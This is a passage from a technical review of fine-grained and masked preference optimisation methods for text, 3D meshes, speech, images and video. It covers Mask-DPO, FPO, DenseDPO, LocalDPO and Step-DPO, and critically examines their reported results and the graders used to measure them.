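A biography can be checked without a simulator by comparing each sentence with a reference document. Gu and colleagues use a checker that does this in Mask-DPO, which applies the correctness mask to factual answers. The loss includes only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. They also trained a model without the mask, which adds to the circuit-design result a second estimate of how much harm errors in preferred answers do.

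### From 32 answers to a masked pair

The starting model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the training set has 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. The model writes 32 answers to each question. An annotator model, ANAH-v2, labels every sentence as right or wrong, and an answer's score is the share of its sentences labelled right. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred sample and the lowest-scoring one the rejected sample.

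Gu and colleagues drop a pair if the two answers are the same, if the preferred one has no right sentence, or if the rejected one has no wrong sentence. Each half of the masked margin therefore contains at least one sentence. The masked sentences stay in the context of the sentences that follow, which causes other problems.

*ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes the annotator, which has 7 billion parameters and works in three steps. It checks whether a sentence makes a verifiable claim, extracts the relevant passages from the reference document, and compares the sentence with them. It then gives the sentence one of four labels: no fact, no hallucination, contradictory (the sentence conflicts with the document) or unverifiable (nothing in the document supports it). Mask-DPO counts the first two as right and the last two as wrong.

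The annotator learned mostly from labels that its earlier versions had produced. Its developers trained the first version on *ANAH* (2024), a dataset of about 12,000 sentences that people had helped to label. They used that version to label answers from more models, retrained on the larger set, and repeated the process with more topics until they had about 822,000 labelled sentences. The final version agreed with the human-checked labels on 89.6% of test sentences, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4. Its accuracy was 81.5% on HaluEval, a separate collection of true and false answers.

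A mask is still useful at that error rate. Suppose a quarter of the sentences in the preferred samples are wrong, and the annotator mislabels 10% of right and wrong sentences alike. Masking the sentences labelled wrong reduces the share of wrong sentences among those the loss pushes up from 25% to just under 4%, but it also removes a tenth of the right ones.

The definitions of the labels may matter more than the annotator's mistakes. A true statement counts as wrong if the reference document doesn't mention it, so training makes it less likely when it appears in a rejected sample. A sentence with no facts counts as right and raises an answer's score. The correctness mask further favours such filler, because it stops training from making similar filler in the rejected sample less likely. Gu and colleagues do not report how much filler the trained model writes. In the one pair of answers they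 print, about the Māori pendant called a hei-tiki, only the trained model's answer ends with "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!"

### How many errors the preferred answers contain

Gu and colleagues used the annotator both to choose the best of several answers to each of their test questions and to score its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct sentences in the chosen answer.

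| Answers sampled per question | Untrained model | Model after Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 70.7 |
| 16 | 73.4 | 89.8 |
| 32 | 76.3 | 90.5 |
| 64 | 76.9 | 92.8 |
| 128 | 79.4 | 93.5 |
| 256 | 81.0 | 94.1 |

Training used the best of 32 answers, so about 24% of the sentences in the preferred answers were probably wrong, if the training questions were about as hard as the test questions. Sampling eight times as many answers would have lowered that by fewer than 5 percentage points. The true error rates are probably higher, because picking the top-scoring answer favours answers in which the annotator missed an error.

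The gap between the two models persists as the number of samples grows. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that training changed what the model knows, rather than only making its better answers more likely. But the gap narrows from 22.9 points to 13.1, and a model can also raise its share of right sentences by leaving out details it often gets wrong, which requires no new knowledge.

### How much the mask adds

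The main test used 177 questions on topics that do not appear in the training data. The sentence counts below are totals over all the answers. FactScore, the second grader, splits an answer into single facts and checks each one.

| Training | Right sentences | Wrong sentences | Share right (ANAH-v2) | Share right (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO without the mask | 447 | 206 | 68.44% | 23.43% |
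| DPO with the mask | 548 | 161 | 77.53% | 25.56% |

Most of the improvement comes from DPO itself. On the first measure, standard DPO accounts for 19.3 of the 28.3 points gained and the mask for the other 9.1. This agrees with the evidence that models can learn from faulty preferred answers, but it also shows that they improve less when the faults are left in. The test answers contain only about 700 sentences, so chance alone gives each score a standard error of at least 1.6 points. The mask's gain is much larger than that.

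A more serious doubt is that the grader, ANAH-v2, also labelled the training data. A model trained on those labels could learn to write sentences that ANAH-v2 wrongly accepts. FactScore was not used to label the pairs, and the mask also accounts for about a third of the gain when measured with it (2.1 of 6.1 points). However, FactScore is an imperfect check. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) consider its fact-extraction method unsuitable for anything but biographies, and these questions also cover places, events and things.

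The two graders gave different results on whether the mask made answers more informative. ANAH-v2 counted 101 more correct sentences from the masked model than from the unmasked one, or about 0.6 more per answer. FactScore counted only 0.2 more correct facts per answer, although a sentence typically contains several. Some of the extra sentences may have been filler, or the graders may have scored the same facts differently.

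The choice of checker for ranking answers mattered about as much as the mask. FactTune, an earlier method, also uses standard DPO but ranks answers by FactScore. When Gu and colleagues applied it to the same starting model, 56.8% of the resulting model's sentences were correct, 11.6 points below standard DPO with pairs ranked by ANAH-v2. FactTune scored slightly lower even when FactScore was the grader, at 22.7% against 23.4%.

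### Fewer errors and fewer facts

Mask-DPO also improved factual accuracy on a different kind of question, raising the FactScore on 183 biographies by 9.1 points. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2025) reports that preference training usually brings little or no gain in factual accuracy outside the training domain, and sometimes a loss.

| Model | Right facts per answer | Wrong facts per answer | FactScore |
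|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 23.58 | 31.59 | 40.47% |

FactScore measures precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, but not completeness, or how much of what the reader wanted to know is in the answer. Mask-DPO removed more than half of the wrong facts from the average biography, but also 28% of the correct ones. Its precision is close to that of the 70-billion-parameter model, whose biographies contain almost twice as many correct facts. Its precision is also 1.4 points higher than FactTune's, but it gives nearly four fewer correct facts per answer.

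Whether the trained model is better overall depends on how much detail a reader wants. Amatya and colleagues use a score that makes this explicit. If an answer has $T$ facts, $S$ of them right, and a complete answer would need $K$ right facts, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S}{K}\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives only rough scores. With $K=20$, the untrained model scores 0.49, Mask-DPO 0.51 and FactTune 0.53. With $K=30$, the untrained model scores 0.43 and Mask-DPO 0.42.

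Training probably favours short answers because of how the pairs are ranked. If a share $s$ of an answer's sentences is right, adding a sentence that is right with probability $p$ raises the expected share only if $p>s$. Adding a sentence that is 70% likely to be right therefore lowers the expected share of an answer that is 80% right, and the safest answer is a single sentence stating the surest fact. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that in ordinary DPO the more factual answer in a pair tends to be shorter, and the model learns to write much shorter answers.

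A mask does not correct this, because it acts only after the ranking has chosen the pair. Training then makes wrong sentences less likely without specifying what should replace them. The model could write a correct version or filler, or end the answer sooner. Gu and colleagues did not test the unmasked model on biographies, so it is unclear whether the mask made the loss of facts worse. On the main test questions, the masked model wrote more correct sentences than the untrained one.

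The paper's printed example shows that training can remove correct information from an answer. The untrained model's answer describes a hei-tiki as a greenstone pendant that Māori women traditionally wore, and the reference document confirms both points. The trained model's answer omits both but notes that the pendant's exact purpose is not well documented.

The precision score can also hide large differences in how much a model writes. Gu and colleagues trained models on answers sampled at different temperatures. Temperatures of 0.75 and 0.8 led to similar shares of right sentences, 76.0% and 77.5%, but the first model wrote 733 right sentences in the test and the second only 548.

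One alternative is to reward right claims by number instead of by share. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r=\sum_{k}(z_k-\epsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. A claim is now worth including whenever its chance of being right exceeds $\epsilon$, however accurate the rest of the answer is. Developers could rank DPO pairs in the same way. Another option is to let the user choose the level of precision. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet a requested share of right facts and compares methods by how many facts they provide at the same share. A comparison of this kind would show whether a sentence mask improves the trade-off or only moves the model towards shorter answers.

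### Where the answers and questions come from

In the standard recipe, the model being trained writes both answers. Gu and colleagues tried two other sources.

| Source of the answers | Right sentences | Wrong sentences | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 548 | 161 | 77.53% |
| Another model, InternLM2-7B | 419 | 297 | 59.43% |
| The model itself, with a reference document for preferred answers only | 877 | 1,347 | 39.43% |

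The last row is almost ten points below the untrained model, even though a reference document should have made the preferred answers much more accurate. In their earlier tests of open models, Gu and colleagues found that such documents reduced the share of hallucinated sentences for every model, including a drop from 69% to 5% for one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Gu and colleagues blame the harm on the difference between the two answers' prompts. After this training, the model wrote more than twice as many sentences as before, with nearly twice as many right ones and almost three times as many wrong ones. These counts suggest that it had learned to write the long, detailed answers that a document makes possible. At test time it had no document and made up the details.

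Masking wrong sentences cannot prevent this failure, because the sentences that teach the habit are correct. The FLAME paper, which describes another factuality method, reports the same effect. For questions about facts, FLAME uses the model's own answers even in supervised fine-tuning, to avoid training the model on things it does not know.

The choice of questions had a smaller effect. Gu and colleagues compared training on fewer topics with training on fewer questions per topic.

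| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

For the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better, by 4.0 points with the smallest set and 1.5 with the middle one. The 1.5-point difference is small enough to be chance. Accuracy was still rising when the data ran out, which is a clearer result.

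Correcting a date in one person's biography gives a model no facts about anyone else, so it is unclear why training on some topics should help with others. Gu and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts about related topics and that training helps them keep those topics apart. To test this, they split the training topics into a half nearer to the test topics and a half further away, measuring distance with Llama's own internal representations. Training on the nearer half gave 73.4% correct sentences, compared with 68.9% for the further half. When they measured distance with another model's representations, the difference was under one percentage point, about the same as between two random halves.

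A simpler explanation is that the model learns which kinds of detail it tends to get wrong and leaves them out for new topics too. The shorter biographies fit this explanation, but the model also wrote more correct sentences on the main test, which suggests that leaving out details is not the only cause.

### Independent comparisons

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Gu and colleagues used. Their grader extracts checkable claims from each answer and checks them against web search results. They did not test Mask-DPO. The most similar method they tested was FactAlign, which also learns from labels on single sentences but uses a different loss that does not need pairs. On biographies, search results supported 34.3% of the claims made by the FactAlign model, compared with 35.1% for the model before this training. None of the five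 methods substantially improved results on any of the four test sets.

The two studies got very different results for FLAME. When Gu and colleagues trained it on their own questions and graded it with ANAH-v2, the share of right sentences rose from 49.2% to 63.0%. In the tests of Amatya and colleagues, the share of supported claims fell from 35.1% to 33.8% on biographies and barely changed on general factual questions, from 61.8% to 62.1%. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, with a smaller training budget than its developers had used, and updated only a small set of added weights, which could explain part of the difference. But the FLAME result of Gu and colleagues also depends on a grader trained on the same topics as the model, as does their main result for Mask-DPO.

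The choice of evidence can change a factuality score more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Two of the researchers judged 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, the grader was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If ANAH-v2 is too strict in the same way, many of the sentences that Mask-DPO makes less likely are true.

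In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o-mini to label whole answers, rather than sentences, as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It also subtracts a constant from the margin of every pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer, so these pairs keep a strong weight for longer.

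Chaduvula and colleagues found that standard DPO on general preference data increased the hallucination rate of five of the seven models they tested. Qwen2-7B's rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8% with standard DPO but fell to 8.2% with their method. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so these figures are open to the same doubt as those from ANAH-v2. Chaduvula and colleagues object that Mask-DPO needs detailed annotation and more computing power, but they did not run it for comparison. When both answers contain hallucinations, their method reduces to standard DPO, so it still reinforces the errors in the preferred answer.

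## Restricting the loss to regions of meshes, speech, images and video

In models that generate 3D shapes, speech or video, a mask can select places on a surface, areas of a picture or stretches of time, much as it selects sentences in text.

### Good and bad triangles in a 3D mesh

Games and films represent objects as meshes, which are surfaces made of small flat faces, usually triangles. *Mesh-RFT* (2025) trains a model that generates a mesh one token at a time from points sampled on an object's surface. Each triangle takes nine tokens, three coordinates for each of its three corners, so a mesh of 5,000 triangles has about 45,000 tokens. Other methods compress meshes into fewer tokens, but *Mesh-RFT* avoids this because one wrong token in a compressed mesh can damage several faces.

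The model wrote eight meshes for each of 10,000 objects. One mesh counts as preferred to another only if it does better on all three of these measures:

- The boundary edge ratio is the share of edges that belong to only one face. A closed surface has no such edges, so they usually indicate holes.
- The topology score measures how well the triangles merge in pairs into regular four-sided faces, which are easier to use in production. The share of faces that merge makes up 40% of the score, and the rest depends on the angles and proportions of the merged faces.
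- The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on the mesh or in the input to the nearest point of the other.

A mesh that wins on all three can still be untidy in regions where the losing mesh is tidy, so the developers also test every triangle. A triangle is good if it merges with a neighbour into a four-sided face and that face scores above a threshold for its angles, proportions and similarity to the faces around it. The test needs no human annotator or reference mesh. However, it measures a face's shape and not its position, so a neat face in the wrong place passes. A well-shaped triangle also fails if no neighbour is free to merge with it.

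Let $\phi_t$ be 1 for the tokens of good faces and 0 for those of bad ones. The margin, as printed in the paper, is

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\sum_t \phi_{w,t}\,\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\sum_t \phi_{w,t}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t})}-\log\frac{\sum_t (1-\phi_{l,t})\,\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\sum_t (1-\phi_{l,t})\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t})}\right],$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is short for the probability of a token given the input points and all earlier tokens. Only good faces count in the preferred mesh and only bad faces in the rejected one. This is the correctness mask, which suits meshes because two versions of an object have different triangles that do not correspond one to one. The developers describe the method as concentrating on low-quality regions, but that is true only of the rejected mesh.

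The formula also adds up probabilities before taking the logarithm, whereas ordinary DPO adds up logarithms. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training doubles the second to 0.2. The usual sum of log-ratios rises by $\log 2\approx 0.69$, but the printed formula rises by only $\log(1.1/1.0)\approx 0.10$. The printed formula therefore gives most of the weight to tokens that already have a high probability. The printed margin also behaves like an average, so a preferred mesh with thousands of good faces does not outweigh a rejected mesh with a few dozen bad ones.

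According to the paper's summary, the method lowers the Hausdorff distance by 17.4% and raises the topology score by 4.9% compared with "global DPO". Those figures exaggerate the effect of the mask, because global DPO was trained on different pairs, ranked by Hausdorff distance alone. The table shows the effect of each change separately, measured on 100 detailed test objects.

| Training | How pairs were ranked | Hausdorff distance (lower is better) | Topology score | Boundary edges |
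|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 0.320 | 76.5 | 0.33% |
| Standard DPO | Hausdorff distance only | 0.292 | 75.7 | 0.28% |
| Standard DPO | All three measures | 0.263 | 77.9 | 0.23% |
| Masked DPO | All three measures | 0.241 | 79.4 | 0.15% |

On the same pairs, the mask lowers the Hausdorff distance by about 8% and raises the topology score by about 2%. Standard DPO with the better ranking accounts for nearly three quarters of the total improvement in distance and about half of that in topology score.

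The rise in topology score is weak evidence, because the face test uses the same criteria as the score. The fall in Hausdorff distance is more convincing, since the face test does not measure position. But this distance depends on the worst point of each mesh, which makes it noisy, and the developers report one result per method.

*Hunyuan3D Studio* (2025) describes a later Tencent system that uses this training to produce 3D objects for games from a picture or a description. This system compresses its meshes, so a single face no longer has its own tokens and the mask has to work on groups of faces. A group counts as good only if every face in it passes one threshold and their average score passes another.

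This rule is cautious in the preferred mesh, where one bad face removes its whole group from the loss. In the rejected mesh, however, one bad face brings its whole group into the loss, so training also makes the good faces in that group less likely. If 5% of faces are bad, independently of one another, and each group has six faces, about 26% of groups fail, and four fifths of the faces in them are good. Bad faces probably cluster in real meshes, which would make the rule more accurate than in this example. *Hunyuan3D Studio* shows the effect of the training only in pictures, where the meshes have fewer holes and broken faces afterwards, and does not compare the method with DPO on whole meshes.

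### Faulty stretches of speech

Many text-to-speech systems also generate tokens, each standing for a short piece of sound. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these systems now seldom get a whole recording wrong. More often, they mispronounce one word or make one pause too long. The paper's method, fine-grained preference optimisation (FPO), marks the tokens in the faulty stretch and treats two types of error differently.

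The first type is a fault in timing or delivery, such as a mispronunciation, an abnormal silence or an unnatural pause. The speech usually recovers afterwards, so FPO marks only the faulty stretch. The second type is a mismatch between the text and the speech, such as repeated or missing words. Such an error tends to cause more errors after it, so FPO marks everything from its onset to the end of the recording. If the system repeats a word near the beginning, FPO marks almost the whole recording and comes close to standard DPO.

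Automatic tools find most of these stretches by transcribing the speech with time stamps and comparing the transcript with the text. For pauses, a language model marks where they should fall, and professional annotators then judge the recordings against those marks.

The text and the formula in the paper do not agree on what happens next. According to the text, only the faulty stretches enter the loss. The printed loss is

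$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i I_i\,\log\sigma(m),$$

where $I_i$ is 1 for a marked token and $m$ is the ordinary margin for the two whole recordings. This would multiply the standard loss by the number of marked tokens and still push on every token in both recordings. If the code followed the formula, any gain would come from giving more weight to pairs with longer faults, and not from a mask. The paper also does not explain which tokens count in the preferred recording. Presumably they are the ones that say the same words correctly.

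Yao, Yang and colleagues tested FPO on CosyVoice, a speech model trained on about 170,000 hours of recordings. The table shows the percentage of Chinese characters and English words that an automatic transcriber transcribed incorrectly. It also shows the share of bad recordings, those with more than 20% of words wrong or a low predicted quality score.

| Training | Training recordings | Wrong characters, Chinese | Wrong words, English | Bad recordings, Chinese | Bad recordings, English |
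|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.26% | 6.97% | 31% | 24% |
| Standard DPO | 1,000 | 7.76% | 6.54% | 17% | 13% |
| Standard DPO | 5,000 | 4.14% | 3.85% | 9% | 8% |
| FPO | 1,000 | 3.92% | 3.15% | 8% | 5% |
| FPO | 5,000 | 3.11% | 2.56% | 3% | 2% |

With 1,000 recordings, FPO did slightly better than standard DPO with 5,000. Its lead in Chinese shrank from 3.8 percentage points with 1,000 recordings to 1.0 with 5,000, so much of the benefit is that FPO learns from fewer recordings. This would be expected if standard DPO can learn which parts of a recording are at fault but needs many pairs to do so.

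The researchers acknowledge that marking a faulty stretch takes longer than choosing the better of two recordings, so using fewer recordings does not necessarily mean less work. Transcription models from the Whisper family both helped to find the mispronunciations and graded the results. Human listeners gave some independent support, preferring FPO in 44.2% of comparisons and standard DPO in 28.7%, with the rest tied.

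FPO did little to improve qualities of a recording as a whole. In Chinese, similarity to the target speaker's voice rose only from 0.65 to 0.66, compared with 0.68 for standard DPO and 0.72 for RIO, which also learns from whole recordings. FPO trains only on stretches marked as faulty, so it gets little training signal from a voice that is slightly wrong throughout.

### From token probabilities to denoising error

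Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which do not write tokens in order. They start from random noise and remove it in steps. In training, developers add noise to a real picture or video $x$ and have the model $G$ predict a known target $v$, from which the original can be recovered. A smaller prediction error means that the model finds $x$ more natural, so DPO for diffusion models uses this error in place of the log-probability:

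$$d(x)=\|v-G_\theta(x_t)\|^2-\|v-G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\|^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[d(x_w)-d(x_l)]\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy version of $x$. Training lowers the error on the preferred sample and raises it on the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

The squared error is a sum over all positions in all frames, just as a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a developer can restrict the sum to a region or a stretch of time. But the prediction at each position depends on the whole noisy picture, so a fault in one place can change the error everywhere else.

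### How a small blur changes the rest of the picture

Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DenseDPO* while trying to stop standard DPO from making a model's videos more static. This happened because people comparing two generated videos tend to choose the one with less movement, since slow videos have fewer visible faults. The researchers produced both videos of a pair from the same real one, by adding a large amount of noise to it twice and having the model remove the noise. The two results had similar movement but differed in detail. Training on these pairs preserved most of the movement, but the videos looked worse than after standard DPO on independent pairs.

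To find out why, the researchers took 5,195 photographs and blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each. They blurred the compressed version that the image model FLUX.1-dev works on, so the rest of the input stayed unchanged. They then added the same noise to the sharp and blurred versions and measured the model's error outside the patch. This error was higher for the blurred version and grew as the blur became stronger.

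DPO with the sharp picture as the preferred sample would lower the error on the untouched region in that picture and raise it on the same region in the blurred one. Larger errors have larger gradients, so the increase would tend to outweigh the decrease, and the model would get worse at the part of the picture that had no fault. Yuan and colleagues found the same effect in text when identical words follow a word that differs. The blurring test supports only the first step of this argument, because it measured errors in an existing model and involved no training.

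Wu and colleagues' remedy is to label each second of video separately. Let $l_f$ be $+1$ if the first video is better in segment $f$ and $-1$ if the second is better. With $d_f$ for the part of the error in that segment, the margin is

$$m=-\beta\sum_f l_f\,\big[d_f(x^0)-d_f(x^1)\big],$$

and segments in which neither video is clearly better drop out. The two videos can swap roles from one second to the next, so the loss also learns from the parts that the worse video gets right. This matters often, because over 60% of the labelled pairs had segments in favour of each video.

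The table gives scores from VisionReward, a model trained to judge videos, on 128 prompts that ask for difficult movement.

| Pairs | Labels | Match to prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Independent | One per video | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| Matched | One per video | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
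| Matched | Majority of segment labels | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.645 |
| Matched | One per segment | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

The fourth row controls for the possibility that people judge short segments more accurately than whole videos, which would improve the labels however the loss used them. When the researchers combined the segment labels into one label per video, the advantage disappeared. The gain of about 0.03 in visual quality on matched pairs therefore comes from applying the labels segment by segment. It is modest compared with the gain of 0.149 from DPO itself on the same kind of pairs.

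Labelling segments solves only part of the problem in the blurring test. If a hand is deformed for one second, the whole frame still counts towards the loss during that second, including the background that both videos share. Wu and colleagues would ideally label every pixel. In a smaller experiment, shortening the segments from one second to half a second raised visual quality slightly, from 0.305 to 0.326, but reduced movement and doubled the amount of labelling.

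Short segments are also easier for an automatic checker to judge. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with people's choices 70% of the time on one-second segments, but only 53% of the time on whole five-second videos, barely better than guessing. Training on o3's segment labels gave a visual quality of 0.368, close to the 0.376 from human labels, but used 5.5 times as many videos. Reversing 20% of the human labels at random lowered visual quality only to 0.368, but reversing 40% lowered it to 0.250. Using only half of the labels lowered it less, to 0.305.

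### Reversing the preference outside a region

Role-swapping needs no annotator if the developer knows in advance where each sample is better. *DreamFuse* (2025) trains a model to insert an object into a background picture, for example by placing a cup in someone's hand. The preferred sample is a realistic combined image. For some pairs, the developers make the rejected sample by pasting the object straight onto the background. The pasted object has no shadow and the wrong perspective, but the background is perfect because it is unchanged.

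The loss therefore prefers the realistic image inside a box around the object and the pasted image everywhere else. With $M=1$ inside the box and 0 outside, it is

$$M\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_w,x_l)+(1-M)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_l,x_w).$$

When the box fitted the object exactly, the object's shadows and reflections fell outside it, where the loss penalised them, and the results got worse. The developers therefore enlarged the box by a factor of 1.5. Even larger boxes weakened the preference for an unchanged background but had little effect on how well the object blended in with its surroundings.

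The measured benefit is small. On 500 test images, standard DPO on other pairs raised the VisionReward score from 5.28 to 5.52, and adding the pasted images with the reversed loss raised it to 5.58. The developers did not report standard DPO on the pasted images, so the extra 0.06 may come from the additional pairs rather than the reversed loss. Their scores also measure overall appeal and match to a description, so they might not reflect better preservation of the background.

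### Damaging good videos on purpose

All these methods leave some faults in the preferred sample and must find them or work around them. *Mind the Generative Details* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using real videos as preferred samples. Its method, LocalDPO, makes each rejected sample by damaging part of the real video. It draws random closed shapes that move from frame to frame, adds strong noise inside them, and has the model fill them in again. At every step it restores the original content outside the shapes, so the two videos differ only in the damaged region. LocalDPO generates one video per prompt and needs no annotators or scoring model.

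The developer knows the damaged region exactly, so the mask needs no checker either. The masked error is

$$d_M(x)=\frac{N}{|M|}\Big(\|M\odot(v-G_\theta(x_t))\|^2-\|M\odot(v-G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t))\|^2\Big),$$

where $M$ is 1 in the damaged region and 0 elsewhere, $|M|$ is the size of the region, $N$ is the size of the whole video, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The loss also gives up to twice the weight to regions with more noise. Huang and colleagues do not rely on the mask alone. They add standard DPO on the whole videos and a small amount of supervised training on the real ones, to keep the model from neglecting the overall structure. Here the supervised term does not reinforce the model's own errors, because a real video contains none.

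The pairs rest on the assumption that the model's version of a region is always worse than the real one. It may sometimes be just as good, in which case training makes the model less likely to generate acceptable content. The researchers point out that random shapes may also miss faces and hands, where viewers notice faults most.

CogVideoX-2B, one of the three models tested, was trained with and without the region loss. With only the whole-video losses, it scored about 0.65 on a standard measure of image quality, slightly below its 0.659 before this training. Adding the region loss raised the score to 0.708. A broader score for quality, movement and match to the prompt rose only from 7.80 to 7.86.

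Part of this gain may come from giving the damaged region more weight rather than from restricting the loss to it. If the region covers a quarter of the video, the factor $N/|M|$ gives each position in it four times the weight it has in the whole-video loss, and the researchers did not test a whole-video loss with a higher weight. Data selection may also have contributed, because the models that scored image quality and beauty had been used to help select the 63,000 real training videos. But selection alone does not explain the result, since supervised training on those videos raised image quality only to 0.660. In a study with 20 people, viewers preferred LocalDPO's videos to those from standard DPO and from supervised training in most comparisons.

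Movement improved less consistently. On one set of prompts, LocalDPO lowered the motion score of CogVideoX-2B from 0.774 to 0.717, while standard DPO on ordinary generated pairs raised it to 0.807. LocalDPO raised the motion score of the larger CogVideoX-5B from 1.60 to 1.67.

LocalDPO also scored higher than DenseDPO on most measures, but the comparison is not a fair test of DenseDPO. Huang and colleagues generated the two videos in each DenseDPO pair independently, whereas Wu and colleagues start both from the same real video. Without matched movement, the same second of two videos can show quite different things, so comparing them piece by piece is much less meaningful.

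Huang and colleagues found that a sound preferred sample did not improve image quality by itself. Pairing the real videos with videos that the model had generated separately gave a score of 0.658, against 0.660 for ordinary generated pairs. The improvement appeared only when the rejected video was a damaged copy of the preferred one and the region loss was in use.

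## Building pairs that differ only where the error is

LocalDPO starts from a good video and damages part of it. With text, developers usually start from a faulty answer by the supervised model and need a second answer that corrects the fault and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. If they can produce one, standard DPO needs no mask, because the answers differ mainly in the correction the model should learn.

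### Comparing a single step of reasoning

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds such pairs for mathematics. Suppose Anna buys four pens at 3 euros each, pays with a 20-euro note and gives half of the change to her brother. The question is how much she keeps.

| Step | Correct solution | Faulty solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 2 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 20 − 12 = 7 |
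| 3 | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 |

Standard DPO pushes down the probability of every step in the faulty solution. The two copies of step 1 follow identical text, so the upward and downward pushes on them cancel. The pushes on step 3 do not cancel, because the text before it differs between the two solutions. Dividing 7 by 2 is correct given a change of 7, but training makes that division less likely.

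Step-DPO finds the first wrong step, here step 2, and moves the correct steps before it into the context. The preferred sample is then just "20 − 12 = 8" and the rejected sample "20 − 12 = 7". With $s_k^w$ and $s_k^l$ for the right and wrong versions of step $k$, the margin is

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_k^w\mid x,s_{<k})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_k^l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right],$$

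and the loss is the ordinary $-\log\sigma(m)$.

The benefit is larger with real solutions, which seldom open with the same words. If the correct solution had begun "Four pens cost 12 euros", standard DPO would have lowered the probability of the correct line "4 × 3 = 12" in the rejected solution, with little to offset it. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives this penalty on correct early steps as the reason for Step-DPO.

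A developer can obtain the right step by having the model continue several times from the end of step 1 and keeping a continuation that reaches the known answer. But cutting the pair down to one step does not guarantee that the right step becomes more probable. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, "No" and "Never" both became less probable even though each answer was a single token, and the same could happen to "8" and "7".

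### Weighting every step

Step-DPO ignores everything after the first wrong step. If the faulty solution had a second, unrelated mistake in step 3, the pair would contain no lesson about it. Xu and colleagues object to this and to the reliance on people or GPT-4 to find the wrong step. In their method, Full-Step-DPO, both complete solutions stay in the pair and each step gets its own weight:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_i\alpha_i^w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s_i^w)-\sum_i\alpha_i^l\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s_i^l)\Big],$$

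$$\alpha_i^w=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},\qquad \alpha_i^l=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 for step $i$, and each $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is conditional on the problem and the earlier steps. Steps with high scores get the most weight in the preferred solution, while steps with low scores get the most weight in the rejected one.

The scores come from a process reward model, which judges individual steps. To train it, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem and labelled every step of a solution right if the final answer was right, and wrong otherwise. Step 1 of Anna's faulty solution would therefore be labelled wrong, although it is sound. The model can still learn that such a step is usually sound, because the same step also appears in solutions that end correctly. Earlier researchers obtained better labels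 by completing the solution several times from each step. Xu and colleagues tried this too, but it changed the accuracy of answers chosen with the model by only about one percentage point.

The weights differ only mildly between steps. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so the weights of a step scoring 1 and a step scoring 0 differ by a factor of at most 1.65. Suppose a rejected solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights are about 0.20, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.30, so about 41% of the downward push still falls on the two good steps.

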